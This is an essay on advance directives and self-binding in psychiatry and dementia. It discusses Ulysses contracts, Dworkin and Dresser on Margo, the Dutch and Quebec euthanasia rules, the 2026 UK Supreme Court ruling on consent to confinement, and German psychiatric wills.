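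This answer works only for a capacity-sensitive directive, one that takes effect when Ruth has lost capacity. If she still has capacity when the trigger is met, she can also release herself from the directive, so the answer doesn't explain why her earlier decision should bind her.

Whether a third party can solve the problem depends on their grounds for enforcing the earlier decision. Suppose Ruth's psychiatrist promises to admit her even if she objects. Because he made the promise to Ruth, she can release him from it, and she appears to do so when she objects. The crew's duty to Ulysses has the same weakness if they owe it to him alone.

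Ruth could instead promise her sister that she will accept treatment. Only her sister could then release her from the promise. But a promise to accept treatment does not give anyone the right to impose it. If Ruth promised her sister to have a hip operation and then refused, her sister could reasonably be angry, but no surgeon could operate.

The Russian's legal document differs from his wife's promise because he cannot revoke it without her consent. Even if he releases her from the promise, the land goes to the peasants unless she agrees to stop it. The Dutch rule that a patient needs her clinician's signature to revoke a declaration has a similar effect. Giving someone else a veto makes it possible to bind a person, but the wife still has to decide whether she ought to use hers against her husband's present wishes. To decide that, she needs to know whether his earlier decision has authority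 over his present one.

### When the later self can still decide

A person who cannot weigh the relevant information generally cannot make a valid directive, and most people accept that she cannot cancel one either. Eighteen of the 50 articles raise concerns about how reliably anyone can assess this ability, but those concerns don't challenge the principle that a person needs it to make or cancel a directive.

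Dworkin's argument that an earlier self should govern someone with dementia does not carry over easily to mania. According to the encyclopedia entry, he thought it applied only when the person had lost the general ability to run her life by her own convictions, not just the capacity for one kind of decision. Ruth has lost her capacity for only one decision, and only for twelve days. A better defence of her directive is that it suspends her authority temporarily and on one subject.

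Binding the later self is harder to justify when she still has capacity. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, argue that doctors should sometimes overrule her even then. They focus on "spiralling", the period between good health and relapse when warning signs have appeared but the person may still pass a capacity test. In an example they take from Spellecy, Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia, does well on medication but from time to time decides she has been well long enough to stop taking it. She grows suspicious, then paranoid, and lives on the streets until the police bring her to hospital. She recovers, returns to work and later stops her medication again.

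Standing and Lawlor start from the claim that capacity comes in degrees. Suppose we could score it out of ten, with five as the pass mark. Lucy scores nine when she writes her directive and six when she refuses treatment. Under an ordinary assessment, her refusal has full force because six is a pass. Standing and Lawlor would either compare the scores and give more weight to the directive, because she scored higher when she wrote it, or raise the pass mark to, say, seven for someone who has written a directive.

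Comparing capacity scores would give earlier selves too much authority. A woman of eighty may score lower than she did at forty, but her forty-year-old self should not get to choose where she lives. Raising the threshold for capacity is more defensible, because it affects only people who have asked for it. But Lucy would then lose the right to decide at a level of capacity that is enough for everyone else, including a patient with the same illness and no directive. Lundahl and colleagues reject this kind of adjustment because they think clinicians must treat someone whose capacity is only marginally reduced as having capacity.

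Standing and Lawlor also compare Lucy to a man about to cross a bridge that he may not know is damaged. If nobody can call out to him, a bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander should let him go. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, because it protects people from choices that may not really be theirs. Lucy's doctors likewise cannot tell whether she has changed her mind or is becoming ill. Standing and Lawlor would let them treat her until she is stable, after which she may cancel her directive.

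But the bystander needs only a minute's conversation, while Lucy's doctors may need weeks. They would also be asking for her view after giving her medication intended to change how she thinks. A defender of the directive can reply that the drug restores the judgement she had when she wrote it. That may be true of Lucy, but it assumes that her judgement when well is the standard, which someone who disputes the directive would not accept.

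Standing and Lawlor distinguish a genuine change of mind from a symptom with a test that Spellecy adapted from Michael Bratman's theory of planning. Plans are more stable than desires, and a person does not normally reconsider a plan whenever she wants something else. Under the test, her change of mind is genuine if she has rationally reconsidered the plan. Assessors would judge how she reached her new decision, not the decision itself.

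Standing and Lawlor illustrate the difference with a patient called Jack. In one version, he makes an appointment to cancel his directive and explains that he no longer wants treatment against his wishes. In another, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped his medication, and he tells the psychiatrist that he is fine without it. Most people would be more inclined to believe Jack in the first version.

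The timing of an objection is useful evidence, but the test favours organised people. Some people change their minds and forget to update the document, as opponents in the UK survey feared. Others may think seriously about compulsory treatment only when it is about to happen. A patient who first reconsiders then may be impulsive, or she may have been putting off an unpleasant subject.

Standing and Lawlor imagine a modern Ulysses on an automated ship. A controller on shore, who is in no danger, has agreed not to release the restrained Ulysses until the ship has passed the Sirens. Ulysses can explain that everyone who has tried to reach them has died, and he says he would happily die in the attempt. He might well pass a capacity test, but Standing and Lawlor think it would be extreme to insist that the controller free him.

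They are probably right about Ulysses, but the story leaves out the main difficulty. Everyone knows that he is under a spell and that it will end when the ship is out of earshot, whereas Lucy's doctors have to infer the equivalent facts about her from her behaviour. The example shows that passing a capacity test need not always settle who should decide, but not that doctors can identify the exceptions.

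Many people think it is worse to treat a patient by force than to let her relapse, because causing harm is generally worse than allowing it. Standing and Lawlor accept the general rule but point to exceptions. For example, a father who deliberately starves his baby does no less wrong than one who smothers her. They add that doctors have a duty of care, and that Lucy, the patient in their example, has asked for help because she expects to be vulnerable. Ignoring her directive could therefore be as serious a wrong as forcing treatment on her. They admit that this argument alone favors neither choice, and they rely on the harm of a full relapse to justify treatment.

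### The case against binding in borderline personality disorder

Lundahl and colleagues examine similar arguments about the Stockholm patients who ask for compulsory admission. One is that a patient's brain leaves her no real choice during a crisis, so compulsion doesn't take a choice away from her. They reply that everyone's decisions depend on their brain, so this argument would also justify compelling healthy people.

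Another argument for binding the later self is that the patient would only be acting paternalistically toward herself. Lundahl and colleagues respond that somebody else has to lock the door, and may also have to restrain or medicate a capable adult. Her earlier agreement does not relieve the staff of responsibility for what they do.

They are also unpersuaded that the directive expresses her authentic self, a claim that appears in some form in 18 of the articles in the 2023 review. People change their values, and an impulsive or destructive desire can still be authentic. If a doctor decides that whichever wish is better for her must be the one she really holds, he is being paternalistic while claiming to respect her autonomy. Standing and Lawlor are open to this charge when they ask which decision best fits what gives the patient's life meaning. They can partly answer it by having the patient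 write down her values in advance, so that the doctor doesn't have to supply them.

Much of Lundahl and colleagues' case concerns whether compulsion helps. They find no evidence that hospital admission protects people with borderline personality disorder from suicide. British guidelines warn that taking over a patient's decisions may weaken her ability to look after herself. She may also learn from compulsion that threatening suicide is how to get help. Lundahl and colleagues cite research linking crisis service use to later suicide risk, although patients in the greatest danger are likely to use these services most. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether a single night's detention has all these effects.

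Much of the disagreement is about how large a loss binding would prevent. Lucy has relapsed repeatedly without her medication and recovered each time she went back on it, so binding her could prevent a large loss. If admission does not prevent suicide, binding the Stockholm patients prevents very little, even if their later objections are likely to be mistakes. These patients would also not meet Standing and Lawlor's own conditions, which require someone to write the directive while free of symptoms and to choose a treatment that has already worked for her.

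A disagreement of principle remains about when to overrule a patient. Lundahl and colleagues require good reason to believe both that she lacks capacity and that the treatment will benefit her, while Standing and Lawlor would overrule a capable patient if she is spiralling. Standing and Lawlor's conclusion is hard to reach from the four premises, because a person who can still make the decision is the obvious person to revoke an earlier one. They have to assume that her earlier self had better judgement and that this gives her earlier self the right to prevail. But people do not usually lose authority over their lives just because their judgement has worsened.

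### Did she know enough?

Ruth has learned a lot from her earlier episodes about what to expect. Standing and Lawlor would let people bind themselves only to treatments they have already tried. They also adopt Dresser's suggestion that the person writing a directive should list circumstances in which staff must ignore it. Ruth might write, for example, that staff may lock the ward door but must let her leave if they would otherwise have to hold her down.

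These measures reduce the risk of surprises, but Ruth cannot know how she will feel about an admission that has not happened yet. Hallich (2024) treats this uncertainty as decisive in *Ulysses revisited*. He distinguishes between whether doctors were justified in treating a patient and whether they did the right thing. In his view, a Ulysses contract justifies them, and so protects them from blame and sanctions, but whether treatment was right depends on whether the patient consents to it afterwards.

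A psychiatrist who follows Ruth's directive may therefore act justifiably but still do the wrong thing if she recovers and rejects what he did. If he leaves her alone and she is later glad, he did the right thing despite her directive. Hallich concludes that Ulysses contracts permit compulsion but should not be morally or legally binding.

Unlike the four premises, this view takes into account that the recovered Ruth knows what the treatment was like and has to live with the results, which the Ruth who signed could only predict. It also explains why a patient might reasonably complain about a doctor who followed her instructions exactly.

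But on the evening of the admission, the psychiatrist can only estimate whether Ruth will later consent, and the results of studies of other patients vary too widely to settle the question. Her directive is probably his best evidence, especially if she wrote it after reflecting on earlier admissions. In practice, he would often follow it for that reason, even if Hallich is right that it does not bind him.

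Treatment can also produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. If a drug left every patient docile and grateful, they would all approve of it afterwards, but that would not make it right to have given it to them. Approval therefore has to come from someone whose judgement the treatment has not distorted. An earlier directive can provide this, because it records what Ruth valued before she was treated. If she approves both before and after, the treatment is much less likely to have caused her gratitude.

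It is also unclear why the last self should have the final say. If it is suspicious for an earlier Ruth to overrule the manic one, it should be somewhat suspicious for a later Ruth to do so too. She may also approve in May and resent it by December. Some patients die or never regain capacity, so they cannot give later consent.

Ruth may have a more practical complaint. She wrote the directive so that she could count on someone to act. If it only permits treatment, she is in the same position as P, who asked for early detention from doctors who were free to wait. On Hallich's view, she has grounds for complaint if the doctors wait and she later condemns their inaction, but by then she has already spent the money and lost the clients.

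### Decisions as part of a story

Widdershoven and Berghmans (2001) treated a Ulysses contract as part of a continuing story in which patient and doctor try to make sense of recurring crises and get some control over them. On this view, the document matters partly because of the conversations that produce it, and it doesn't have to cover every situation. When Ruth raised her spending limit after a false alarm at Christmas, she was correcting an interpretation of her illness that she and her psychiatrist had reached together.

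This fits recurring illness better than the picture of two selves competing for control. A contract written once may be poorly informed, but one that Ruth has revised after each episode is less likely to miss something important. Two articles in the 2023 review also suggest that a directive can support a patient's identity by giving her a narrative that connects her well and ill periods. Their suggestion does not depend on DeGrazia's claim that a life story can create rational concern for one's future, because Ruth already has ample reason to care what happens to her next month.

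The narrative approach is less useful when people dispute the story. Ruth may say on the ward that she is not relapsing, and that this is the week she finally stopped being timid. People sometimes change their lives abruptly, and a psychiatrist who helped shape her earlier story may be slow to recognise such a change. Her psychiatrist also has more power than she does over which version goes into her medical record. He can take her account seriously, but he still has to decide that night whether to admit her.

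## Whose wishes govern when a person with dementia seems content?

Ruth recovers within a fortnight and can then tell her psychiatrist whether he did the right thing. A person with advanced dementia will not recover, so nobody can settle a dispute about her care by asking her later. She may also be happy, even if she dreaded dementia when she was well. If she refused treatment in advance for this stage, her carers have to choose between honouring that refusal and treating a patient who seems to be enjoying herself.

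### Margo

Much of the philosophical debate concerns a real 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom Andrew Firlik described in 1991, when he was a medical student, and called Margo. He visited her every day in her flat, where an attendant looked after her and several locks kept her from wandering out at night. She said she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around between visits. At her art class she painted much the same picture every time. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

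In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, with full capacity, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He asked whether her doctors should obey it now.

Dworkin's answer depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or being free of pain. Critical interests concern how one's life goes as a whole, such as bringing up children well, doing good work or being loyal to friends. A person may not notice when something damages her critical interests. If her closest friend betrays her for years and she never finds out, her life has gone worse than she thinks, although it has felt just as pleasant.

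He then gave two arguments for obeying the refusal. The first is that autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Dworkin rejected the view that we respect people's choices only because they usually know what is good for them, since we also let them make choices that are plainly bad for them. That view would give Margo's document little authority, because she wrote it before she knew what dementia was like. On Dworkin's view, her present wishes have no claim based on autonomy, because she can no longer shape her life in this way. Her refusal should be obeyed because it is the last decision she made while she still could.

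The second argument is about what is good for Margo. She has forgotten her critical interests, but Dworkin thought she still had them, just as the betrayed friend does. If she believed that years of dependence and confusion would spoil the life she had made, keeping her alive harms her, even if she enjoys her life now. Dworkin accepted that other people might have good reasons to treat her anyway, but thought they would still be violating her autonomy.

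### What Margo has now

Replying to Dworkin in a 1995 article, *Dworkin on Dementia*, Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much as he supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. She argued that many people live day to day, and that a rule giving priority to this coherence would impose one outlook on everyone.

She also objected that people write these documents in ignorance. A patient who refuses antibiotics in hospital will normally hear from a doctor what is likely to happen, and can ask questions. Someone filling in a form at home may be relying only on a frightening picture of dementia. Unlike Ruth, who can correct her directive after each episode, Margo never gets a chance to revise hers.

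Dresser argued mainly that doctors should judge treatment by what it offers Margo now, because Margo can enjoy her days, which death would take away, and can no longer be disappointed by how her life story ends. She also thought the state had its own reasons to protect people who cannot protect themselves.

The argument from ignorance works against many documents but not all. A woman who nursed her mother through ten years of dementia knows a lot about it, including that her mother was sometimes cheerful. If she writes that she wants no antibiotics "even if I seem happy", she has already considered what is supposed to make her refusal unreliable. Dresser would then have to rely on Margo's present interests alone. Dworkin's argument is also incomplete. He shows that the earlier Margo still has something at stake, but not that this always outweighs several years of good days.

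### Caring about things without remembering much

Agnieszka Jaworska challenged an assumption shared by both sides when she argued, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), that many people with dementia can still value things even if they can no longer think about their lives as a whole.

Valuing something is more than wanting it. Someone who values her friendship with her sister thinks she would lose something if she stopped caring about it, whereas someone who wants an ice cream doesn't usually think she would be making a mistake if the craving passed. Values are also tied to self-respect, so a person may feel proud when she lives up to them and ashamed when she doesn't.

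One of Jaworska's examples was Dr B, a patient with Alzheimer's whom the psychologist Steven Sabat had studied. Dr B had little interest in the activities at his day centre, but taking part in Sabat's research mattered to him because he saw it as serious scientific work. He could not have organised a research project himself, but Jaworska thought that people like him could still be autonomous with help, because they supply the values and their carers can work out how to act on them.

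Jaworska would put a patient's current values ahead of earlier ones as long as the patient can still value things. Once the patient has only passing desires, this argument is no longer a reason to reject Dworkin's conclusion that her earlier wishes should govern.

It will often be hard to tell whether a patient still cares about an activity or only enjoys it. A daughter may think her mother takes pride in her painting, while a nurse thinks she just finds it a pleasant way to pass the morning. A patient may also keep the ability to care about some parts of life after losing it for others. For example, a man may still care intensely about being polite to visitors but have no view about whether to go on living.

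### Antibiotics for pneumonia

Suppose Margo catches pneumonia. A week of antibiotic tablets will probably cure it, and without them she will probably die, though staff can keep her comfortable. She refused antibiotics in her document, but she now knows nothing of this and will happily take a tablet with her lunch.

| View | What decides the matter | Should she get the tablets? |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Her earlier decision and her critical interests | No, only care for her comfort |
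| Dresser | What treatment offers her now | Yes, since a small burden buys more good days |
| Jaworska | Whether she still values anything that she needs to live for | Yes if she does; if not, Dworkin's answer may stand |

The dispute is largely confined to patients who are seriously impaired but still enjoy life. If Margo were bedridden, frightened whenever anyone touched her, and able to take antibiotics only through a drip that she kept pulling out, Dresser could also decide against treatment.

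Reversing the case helps test Dworkin's argument. Suppose a devout man wrote that doctors must prolong his life as long as possible, and he is now in constant distress that drugs barely relieve. By Dworkin's reasoning, his earlier convictions have the same authority as Margo's. Anyone who finds this harder to accept may have agreed with Margo's opinion of dementia rather than with the principle that her earlier decision governs.

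The best compromise is to require the document to address contented dementia specifically. If Margo merely refused treatment "if I get Alzheimer's", she may never have imagined being content, and her doctors have good reason to give her the tablets. If she described contented dementia and refused treatment anyway, the case for obeying her is much stronger. English law leaves room for a similar distinction, because a refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances she did not foresee would have affected her decision. Margo's doctors could argue that her contentment is such a circumstance if she did not address it in her document, but hardly if she did. They could also ask whether she has done anything clearly inconsistent with the refusal, but cheerfully taking a tablet probably would not count when she has no idea what she once refused.

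### The Dutch euthanasia case

A doctor who follows an advance refusal lets an illness take its course, but one who carries out an advance request for euthanasia ends the life of someone who may no longer understand what is happening. Since 2002 Dutch law has allowed this if the patient made a written request while she could still judge her own interests. No doctor has to agree, and one who does must also meet the ordinary requirements for euthanasia, including being satisfied that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

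The hardest case so far concerned a 74-year-old woman who had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's in 2012. She had watched her mother live with dementia in an institution and was determined to avoid the same. Soon after the diagnosis she signed a euthanasia request with a dementia clause, which said she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still able to decide to some degree. In 2015 she revised the clause to ask for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, and again wrote that she did not want to go into a home for people with dementia.

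By March 2016 her husband could no longer look after her, and she moved into a nursing home. She was distressed for much of the day. She often said she wanted to die, but when people asked her about it she sometimes said it was not yet time. The home's doctor, a specialist in the care of older people, concluded after observing her for several weeks that she no longer understood what euthanasia was. Two independent doctors agreed that the legal requirements were met.

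On 22 April 2016 the doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her and later gave her more by injection. When the doctor began to inject the drug that would put her into a coma, the woman moved as if to get up. Her family held her while the doctor finished.

A euthanasia review committee found that the doctor had not acted with due care, partly because the document was ambiguous. The patient had asked for euthanasia when she thought the time was right, which seems to reserve the decision for herself. A disciplinary tribunal reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal tribunal reduced this to a warning. Prosecutors also charged the doctor, in the first prosecution of a doctor under the 2002 Act, but the District Court in The Hague acquitted her in September 2019. It held that she did not have to ask a patient with such deep dementia whether the patient still wanted to die.

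On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and overturned the disciplinary decision. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia if the request covers that situation and the other legal requirements are met. If the document is unclear, the doctor may use other evidence to interpret it, such as what the patient told her family and her own doctor. But the doctor must also watch for anything in the patient's behaviour or words that counts against going ahead. The doctor may sedate the patient first if there is reason to expect her to react unpredictably.

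The ruling gives an earlier request less power than Dworkin gave Margo's refusal. A Dutch doctor may not end the life of a contented patient, whatever she wrote earlier, because the patient must be suffering unbearably at the time. Her request establishes only what she wanted done about such suffering.

It remains troubling that the doctor resolved the ambiguity against a woman who sometimes said "not yet". If she no longer understood the question, those words were poor evidence that she had decided to go on living, but they were still some evidence of how bad her life seemed to her, and so of whether her suffering was unbearable. Hiding the sedative also removed her last chance to resist. Defenders can answer that explaining the procedure would only have frightened her. That is probably true, but it could also be true of a patient who would have understood enough to refuse.

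Dutch doctors rarely perform euthanasia on patients with advanced dementia. In 2024 the review committees received 9,958 reports of euthanasia, of which 427 involved dementia. Nearly all of those patients were at an early stage and could still make the request themselves. Six had advanced dementia, and their doctors relied on a written request.

### Advance requests in Quebec

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024. Its law addresses in advance the problem that the Dutch courts had to solve. The person must already be diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will take away her capacity. With help from a doctor or specialised nurse, she describes the signs that should lead to aid in dying, such as no longer recognising her children. She then makes the request before a notary or two witnesses, and it goes into a register.

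These signs prompt an assessment but are not enough on their own. Two professionals must later agree that she shows them repeatedly. They must also have reason to believe, from her condition, that she is enduring physical or psychological suffering that they cannot relieve in a way she would find tolerable. As in the Netherlands, a contented patient should not qualify, although this will depend largely on how doctors recognise psychological suffering in someone who cannot describe it.

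In Quebec, a person can request an assisted death in advance, but staff must respect her refusal if she resists when the time comes, even though she then lacks the capacity to make or withdraw a request. The request therefore cannot work as a Ulysses contract, because she cannot instruct doctors in advance to ignore her resistance.

Canada's federal Criminal Code did not allow these requests when the Quebec rules took effect. Quebec's director of prosecutions told prosecutors not to charge professionals who followed the provincial law, so their protection depended on that policy. A narrower federal exception, introduced in 2021, let a person agree to an assisted death on a set date even if she lost capacity before then, provided that her natural death was reasonably foreseeable and assessors had already approved her. Her agreement lapsed if she showed refusal or resistance by words, sounds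 or gestures. Involuntary responses to touch, such as flinching at a needle, did not count.

That qualification is sensible, but it is hard for the person giving the injection to apply. The Dutch patient's attempt to get up might have been a reflex or the closest she could come to saying no. Under the federal rule, the doctor would have had to decide on the spot which it was.

### Contentment as consent to confinement

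In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave the present wishes of people without capacity much more weight in a separate area of law, on confinement. Under article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the state may deprive a person of liberty only by a lawful procedure, and she must be able to challenge it in court. A deprivation of liberty has three elements: the person is confined for a material length of time, she has not validly consented, and the state bears some responsibility.

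In *Cheshire West* (2014), the court had adopted an "acid test" under which a person was confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, whether or not she liked living there. Lady Hale wrote, "A gilded cage is still a cage." Lawyers generally understood the case to mean that a person who lacked capacity to decide about her care could not validly consent to confinement. If a local authority had arranged Margo's care, the locks on her door and her constant attendant would have brought her within the test, however happy she was.

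As a result, the number of assessments rose sharply. Walker (2026), in *Rule of law*, reports that England had 13,000 cases under its main scheme of safeguards in 2013–14 and ten times as many a year later. By 2024–25 there were 364,900 applications.

The new case arose because Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to change the official guidance so that people without capacity could consent by showing that they were happy with their care. Seven justices unanimously held that he could, and overruled *Cheshire West*. Lord Sales and Lady Simler (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, wrote that the European court had never used an acid test. That court looks at the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply them, and no single factor is decisive. In borderline cases it helps to ask how closely the arrangements resemble a prison cell.

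Valid consent under article 5 is separate from capacity in domestic law. A person can give it if she is conscious of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances and can show in some way that she accepts them. Her attitude then carries "usually decisive weight". If she shows that she does not accept her circumstances and the restrictions are severe enough, she has usually been deprived of her liberty. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about what she feels.

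Sales and Simler illustrated this with MEG, one of the people in the 2014 case, who lived in a small NHS home. She took tranquillisers and had occasional outbursts, and staff sometimes restrained her. The court nevertheless thought she had validly consented, because she was generally happy there, showed no wish to leave, and her medication did not seem to stop her forming a view. It also thought her life was too close to normal to count as confinement.

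An older European case shows how the approach applies to someone who changes her mind. In *HM v Switzerland*, the authorities placed an elderly woman in a care home because she was suffering from serious neglect. She objected at first but later agreed to stay. The European court found no deprivation of liberty, even while she was objecting. The regime was open, so the case is a weaker guide to locked wards.

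The court, in a judgment by Sales and Simler, also held that a patient in the last stage of dementia has no physical liberty to take away if she cannot control her body or express any view, even by gesture. So a woman in a locked care home may fall outside article 5 while she is content there, come within it if she starts trying to leave, and fall outside it again when she can no longer move or protest.

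This kind of consent has a limited effect. According to the commentary in 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report*, domestic law still does not allow staff to infer consent to care from someone who lacks capacity. They must decide in that person's best interests. Margo's good mood could therefore count as consent to the locks on her door but not to her antibiotics.

### Could she consent years earlier?

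Suppose a woman in the early stages of dementia visits a care home, likes it, and writes that she agrees to live there later even if the staff lock the doors. Under the Northern Irish draft guidance, which the court attached to its judgment, a person with capacity "cannot consent pre-emptively" to a deprivation of liberty for a time when she may have lost that capacity. Staff must look at her attitude once she has lost capacity.

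That wording is the minister's, not a ruling by the court, which also noted that the draft needs revision. But it fits the court's own test, which is whether a person accepts "the situation they are in". A document someone wrote before moving to a place can hardly show how she feels about living there.

Earlier wishes may still count against confinement. *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the government's guidance for England and Wales, tells assessors to consider whether a person's previously expressed wishes or past behaviour could indicate an objection to their present arrangements. A woman's written statement that she would never accept a locked door may therefore lead to an independent assessment, even if she now seems settled. Under the Northern Irish draft, a written statement accepting a locked door has no corresponding effect.

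This difference makes sense if an assessment mainly protects people against mistakes. Wrongly treating old consent as current could leave an unhappy woman locked in with nobody checking on her, while the same mistake about an old objection leads only to an unnecessary visit from an assessor.

A person may also be able to arrange consent in advance by appointing an attorney. Sales and Simler wrote that when a person cannot express any view, a court might in an appropriate case look to the view of whoever has authority to make decisions for her. The commentators at 39 Essex Chambers ask whether this includes an attorney she appointed while she had capacity. If it does, she could choose who would consent to her future confinement, though she could not consent to it herself. The commentators doubt that the court meant to give the same power to care staff making ordinary best-interests decisions,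 because the European court rejected something very similar in an earlier British case.

### The charities' objections and the court's answer

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society had asked the court to keep the old test. They argued that treating a confined person as consenting removes her safeguards without loosening the restrictions on her. In Mind's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’*, the three charities warn that hundreds of thousands of people could lose independent checks, advocates and automatic legal aid. One of their examples is an older person with advanced dementia whose carers restrain and sedate her at home with no outside oversight.

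They overstate the ruling when they also say that the law may now treat passive people as consenting even when they are sedated. The court said that mere compliance may not be enough, and that drugs capable of suppressing objections make compliance weaker evidence. *When compliance is not consent* (Open Justice Court of Protection Project, 2026) describes an early case in which District Judge Clarke thought that a sedated man's consent would probably not be valid even if he gave it.

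The charities have a stronger argument when they ask who will notice that a resident is not really content. She may say she is happy because she is afraid of her carers or does not want to be a burden. Under the old test, an independent assessor would visit her anyway. Now the home's manager, who has an obvious interest in finding her content, may do so and never refer her. Craig Wells (2026) raises a related constitutional objection in *The Discipline of Reasons*, arguing that the court may have allowed a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody shall be detained except by the law of the land.

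The court answered that difficulty in interpreting some people's wishes does not justify ignoring everyone's. Sales and Simler thought dignity requires others to respect a person's own view of whether she is happy at home, even if she cannot decide about her care. Repeated assessments can also be upsetting, particularly when strangers keep asking whether someone should live in the place she regards as home. Sales and Simler added that other rights still protect her, especially the right to respect for private life, and that councils must investigate concerns about her safety.

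Defenders of the ruling include Northern Ireland's Attorney General, who brought the case. Scotland's Mental Welfare Commission had also argued for giving weight to the views of people without capacity. In the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Polly and AGNI* (2026), a relative of a brain-injured woman says the old safeguards brought crucial benefits but also failed in some ways and may have caused harm.

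The court was right that a happy resident's position differs from a prisoner's, but she may still need an independent visitor. Someone has to establish that she really is happy, and the remaining protections are less useful for that because they mostly depend on somebody raising a concern. Northern Ireland's plans would partly address this by requiring staff to record why they think a person consents and to review it at least once a year. Staff could face civil or criminal liability if they could not show that she consented. A visitor from outside the home would be a better check than a form that its own staff fill in.

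The ruling took effect at once. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) note in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that nobody can appeal against it to the European court, because it did not decide any individual's rights. In July, Parliament's human rights committee questioned the government about its response to the ruling. The committee received a reply in September and then sent further questions, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources*, whose author was one of the Attorney General's barristers.

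Staff have to deal with residents whose wishes change during the day. A woman with dementia may be cheerful at breakfast but put on her coat every evening and try the front door because she wants to go home to her mother. MEG's outbursts were only occasional and did not cancel her consent, but this woman tries to leave every day. The government's guidance tells the care home to refer her to the local authority, which can arrange an independent assessment.

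## Can a person arrange in advance to go on being treated as capable?

Others may judge that the woman who tries the care home's front door every evening cannot decide where to live. Some people want to rule out such judgements about themselves in advance. They write the opposite of a self-binding directive, instructing clinicians never to overrule them, whatever state clinicians later think they are in. Under German law they can get much of what they want, but they can't stop others from judging their capacity.

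### Szasz's psychiatric will

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz wanted to separate psychiatry from the state, much as the American founders had separated the church from it. Most people believe that an insane person cannot competently refuse treatment, so he looked for a legal device that would work even if they were right. In *The psychiatric will*, Szasz (1982) proposed that a competent adult should be able to refuse all coercive psychiatry in advance.

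Szasz's model was the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. American courts tended to accept that a rational patient may refuse treatment even if she will die, and even for foolish reasons. Szasz argued in the magazine article *Psychiatric Self-Defense* that compulsory psychiatry rarely saves a life, so a legal system that lets someone refuse a life-saving transfusion has no good reason to stop her from refusing an antipsychotic.

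Szasz described two versions. In the weaker one, the state may treat people by force unless they have signed a refusal. In the stronger one, it may do so only if they have signed an authorisation. He preferred the stronger version but expected legislators to find the weaker one easier to accept.

The default matters a great deal because few people sign such documents. If only 7% of people signed psychiatric wills, the same share as made directives in the French control group, the other 93% would remain open to compulsion under the weaker version. Under the stronger version they would be exempt, including many who would have wanted help but had never thought about it.

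Szasz's psychiatric will could also serve as a Ulysses contract, since someone might use it to authorise compulsory admission but forbid drugs, or the reverse. Most people who want one kind of document would not want the other, though. Bielby's *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment* cites the lawyer Audrey Macklin, who wrote in 1987 that someone who signs a Ulysses contract wants protection from psychosis, whereas "the maker of a psychiatric will seeks protection from psychiatry".

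A person's history can justify either fear. Ruth lost money and clients because help came too late. Jonas, a hypothetical piano tuner in Cologne, hears voices he has learned to live with. His worst memories are of two hospital admissions when staff held him down and injected him.

Jonas's document is easier to defend than Ruth's in one respect. If Jonas objects to treatment on the ward, his present wishes match his earlier ones, unlike Ruth's, and a psychiatrist who treats him overrides both. If he wants treatment, the document does not prevent it, because it forbids only coercion.

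Szasz's comparison with Jehovah's Witnesses is weaker for the few psychotic patients who endanger their families or the staff who look after them, because a Witness who refuses blood endangers only herself.

### The German form that refuses examination

Germany has had a statute on advance directives since 2009, now section 1827 of its Civil Code. Any adult with capacity can make a binding refusal in writing, without seeing a doctor or a notary, whatever the type or stage of their illness. The document must describe the situation and the treatment it covers. Gloeckler and Scholten point out that section 1832 allows compulsory treatment only if it complies with the patient's directive, so a valid refusal prevents it.

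Campaigners used this statute to write the PatVerfü, a ready-made form in the tradition of Szasz's will. In the English version on the website of PsychRights, an American legal campaign, the signer denies that psychiatric illness exists and calls psychiatric diagnoses slander. He forbids anyone to give him such a diagnosis and forbids all psychiatric specialists to examine him. He also appoints a representative to act for him.

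The ban on examination is meant to prevent compulsion. To treat Jonas by force for his own good, doctors must first establish that he lacks capacity, which requires examining him. The campaign page *Does an Advanced Directive Protect against Psychiatrist Claim of danger?* claims that the form legally prohibits any unwanted psychiatric treatment and any detention based on a psychiatric diagnosis.

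Germany's psychiatric association, the DGPPN, disagrees. According to its *Patientenverfügungen und psychische Erkrankung* (2023), nobody can refuse in advance to be examined to find out whether he needs to be detained or given a guardian. Jonas does not have to cooperate, but a psychiatrist can still observe him and talk to people who know him, and may interpret his silence as a symptom.

The form also has a logical problem. A German advance directive takes effect only once the person can no longer consent, so if the ban on examination depends on the directive, it starts only after Jonas has lost capacity, and somebody has to establish that he has. Before then he can refuse treatment in the ordinary way, but a court can still have him examined.

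DGPPN also says that a directive cannot prevent detention to avert danger to the patient or others, though it can prevent detention for treatment under guardianship law. Gloeckler and Scholten describe the law as more protective, because a patient's directive yields to detention only when he might harm someone else. The difference matters to Jonas if he becomes suicidal, because on DGPPN's reading a hospital could lock him in for his own safety but could not give him the drugs he had refused.

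The association has since published its own form, *Patientenverfügung für den Bereich der psychischen Gesundheit*, which includes an option to refuse all psychiatric treatment. The signer acknowledges that refusing may cause severe and permanent harm, and that the refusal will not count if the reason for compulsion is danger to others. The form therefore offers something close to Szasz's weaker version, at least for treatment.

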